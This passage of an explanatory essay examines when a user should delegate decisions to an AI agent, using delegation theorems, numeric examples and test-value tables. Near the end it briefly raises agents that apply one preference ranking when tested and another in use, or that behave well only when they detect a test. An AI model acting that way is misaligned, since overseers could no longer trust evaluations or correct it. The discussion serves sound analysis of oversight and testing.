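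Under total trust, a user who learns that the agent's estimate of a quantity is at least $t$ must also estimate that quantity to be at least $t$. A hospital might accept this for corridor traffic, but total trust would also require it to trust the robot's estimates of next year's drug prices. People seldom trust anyone that widely. As Dorst and colleagues remark, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

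When the agent's values may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result. Write $U$ for user utility, $V$ for the agent's utility, and $K$ for the full facts about what the agent believes and wants. The user can safely delegate every decision if and only if, for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$E_{\text{user}}[U(a)\mid K]>E_{\text{user}}[U(b)\mid K]\;\Rightarrow\;E_{\text{agent}}[V(a)]>E_{\text{agent}}[V(b)]$$

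Before a user delegates every decision to the agent, the agent must prefer $a$ to $b$ whenever the user would, if the user knew all of the agent's beliefs and values. Suppose that, for some particular beliefs and values, the user would prefer $a$ but the agent would choose $b$. We can then construct a decision whose two options are identical unless the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, in which case one option gives $a$ and the other gives $b$. Delegating this decision can only make the user worse off, and it is included when the user delegates everything.

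The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that it might pick either of two options when it is indifferent between them. There must be two outcomes that the user ranks differently, each of which some action would guarantee. For any two actions, there must also be a third that matches one of them in some circumstances and the other in the rest. The proof uses this last condition to construct its awkward decision, but most machines are far from meeting it.

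A hospital robot that sets $w$, the weight it puts on not startling people, at 200 in a ward that sets it at 100 fails the universal standard, because it would choose wrongly at some possible junction. But if the building has only the two junctions from the earlier question test, the robot chooses as the ward would at both, so the hospital loses nothing by handing over every delivery.

### Handing over one kind of problem

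For a limited class of decisions, the user and agent don't have to agree about the facts. Herrmann and colleagues describe a user who thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. A forecaster will say either 60% or 40%. The user thinks the forecaster is far too cautious, so the user would be certain of rain after hearing 60% and of no rain after hearing 40%.

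At a price of 50 cents, a user deciding alone can only break even on average. The forecaster would buy the bet only when rain was coming, for an average gain of 25 cents. At any other price, delegating is never worse than deciding alone. If the price were 90 cents and the forecast 60%, the user would want to buy and the forecaster would refuse. Delegating is still right, because the user's only alternative to the forecaster's judgement is an uninformed guess.

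In another of their examples, Bob has better information than Alice but different values. Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She would always open it, and would average 2.00. Bob gets to see one value that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, his decisions would average 2.33 for her. But opening the box also brings Bob a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3, with equal probability. With the bonus, he opens the box whatever he has learned, and Alice averages 2.00. With the penalty, he opens it only if he has ruled out the −5, and she averages 1.83. Overall she averages 1.92, so she should keep the decision. Bob's information raised her average by 0.33, but his misalignment lowered it by 0.42.

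Reach can outweigh both. In a third example, Alice meets three boxes equally often. Opening them is worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and by refusing the last she averages 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also meets two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.90. Alice would still gain by delegating if he kept anything less than 1.23 per box. Greater reach can also do harm, because an agent may have options the user would never have had, such as skilled manipulation. A robot that can call the lifts could serve more wards, but it could also delay a patient on the way to surgery.

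To compare agents with different reach, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score equal to the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones. Lower scores are better. Because missed gains count as losses, the score can favor the option with the lower average payoff. An agent that takes a payoff of 4 half the time and passes up a payoff of 10 the other half has a score of 5 − 2 = 3. A user who acts alone and always gets 1 has a score of −1. By this measure the user should not delegate, although delegating would double the average payoff from 1 to 2. Comparing average payoffs avoids this problem.

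### How good the match has to be

Consider a user who gains 7 on average by acting alone. An agent would gain 9.5 for the user if its values match the user's, and would cost $h$ if they don't. The user puts the chance of a match at 90%. Delegating is worth

$$0.9\times 9.5-0.1\,h = 8.55-0.1\,h$$

which is more than 7 only while $h$ is below 15.5. The user doesn't have to know $h$ exactly, only which side of 15.5 it lies on. Turning the sum round gives the chance of a match that the user needs before delegating:

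$$p^{*}=\frac{7+h}{9.5+h}$$

If a mismatch causes no loss, 74% is enough. If it causes a loss of 100, the user needs 97.7%. A more capable agent lowers this threshold, but not by much when the possible loss is large. If a matching agent gained 12 instead of 9.5, the user would still need 95.5% at $h=100$.

The figures should include everything the user cares about, which may be more than better outcomes. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that people are penalized heavily for bad decisions that others can blame on the AI and get less credit for good ones. If blame took an average of 3 points from the user even with a matching agent, the 9.5 would fall to 6.5. The user would then do better deciding alone, even if a mismatch were harmless.

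### When another test is worth its cost

A perfect test would tell the user before deployment whether the agent's values matched. The user would delegate to a matching agent and otherwise act alone, for an average of 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.25. The test is worth 9.25 minus the best average the user could get without it. This difference is the expected value of perfect information. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses it as an upper limit on the value of any test and calculates the value of a specific test separately. The last column below is for a test that passes 10% of mismatched agents and fails 5% of matching ones.

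| Cost of a mismatch, $h$ | Match needed | Best choice untested | Value of perfect test | Value of imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | delegate | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 15.5 | 90% | tie | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 97.7% | act alone | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | act alone | 2.25 | 0 |

The value of a perfect test stops rising at $h=15.5$ because, beyond that point, the user would not have used an untested agent anyway. The imperfect test is most useful near the same point, where the choice between using the agent and acting alone is closest. At $h=1{,}000$ it is worthless, because a pass raises the chance of a match only to 98.8%, and the user would act alone whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that, in general, evaluating an agent already in service has no value if no finding could change what the firm does. For the imperfect test to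 be useful at $h=1{,}000$, it would have to pass fewer than about 2.1% of mismatched agents.

These values are per decision. Over 1,000 decisions with $h=100$, the imperfect test is worth about 1,070, so it is worth buying at a price of 500. This assumes that an agent matches the user on every decision or on none. If the agent goes wrong on one decision in ten, certifying it as a whole won't help. The user needs a way to recognise those decisions in advance and make them personally.

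A user could also skip the test and learn from experience by delegating some decisions and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this and found that the user's choices usually settled on the better option. They recommend this approach only where stakes are low or the decision repeats, since the user bears the consequences of mistakes made while learning.

Success on a small scale may not justify deployment on a larger one. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, an AI system handles 300 cases a day, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action costs $200. The yearly loss is $219,000, which is within the company's limit of $300,000 even without any review. At 1,644 cases a day the loss would be $1.2 million, so reviewers would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions. A team that can check 600 cases a day and spots 85% of the faults in them would stop only 31%.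 The pilot would have gone well without revealing this shortfall. If a person approves every action a system takes, Srivastava also refuses to count the resulting evidence towards letting the system act alone.

### Agents whose utilities nobody can read

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the user and agent both maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice, particularly for neural networks, but argue that the theory still shows how a rational user would delegate. They add that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even with a transparent, rational agent, delegating to an opaque one can only be harder.

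The second reply is convincing for universal delegation. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, any user with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one of those choices, unless all three options are equally good to them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such cycles in seven language models. One model, asked whom a runaway car should hit, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. If these models work that way, an agent might apply one ranking during a test and another in use.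 The user would then face the case above, in which an agent goes wrong on some decisions and not others.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models ranked investments consistently and that all were averse to risk. In models with public weights, they could read the internal score behind each one-word answer and treat it as a utility. Moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a clearly worse one, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, but this mattered only when two options were nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Designers may therefore be able to set and measure an agent's preferences in one narrow task, provided that they test the close calls in several arrangements. According to *A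 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such findings vary with the prompt, model, version and domain, so designers should not assume that the result carries over.

For one class of decisions, the user does not need the agent's utilities, because the comparison with acting alone depends on what the agent does and how good the results are by the user's own standards. The user's 9.5, 90% and $h$ could come from records of an agent that has no utility function. With such an agent, designers lose the guarantee for fully aligned agents, which requires a reward they can compute, and the short question tests, which infer all of an agent's choices from a few. They can still count failures in a simulator, sample the agent's behaviour against many separate requirements, and verify a small mechanism that blocks forbidden actions. Sampling cannot rule out an agent that behaves well only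 when it detects a test, so the user should allow for some false passes.

Test results also go out of date if the agent can change after approval. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 scored interviews conducted by an AI job interviewer. They estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change from any logged update. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden shifts, but the interviewer's reliability changed even when its developers had recorded no changes to it.

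A blocking mechanism limits the harm a mismatch can do. If it cuts $h$ from 100 to 10, the match the user needs falls from 97.7% to 87%, and a user who is 90% sure can delegate without learning more about the agent's values. The lower figure applies only if the mechanism can detect the harms that make up most of the 100.
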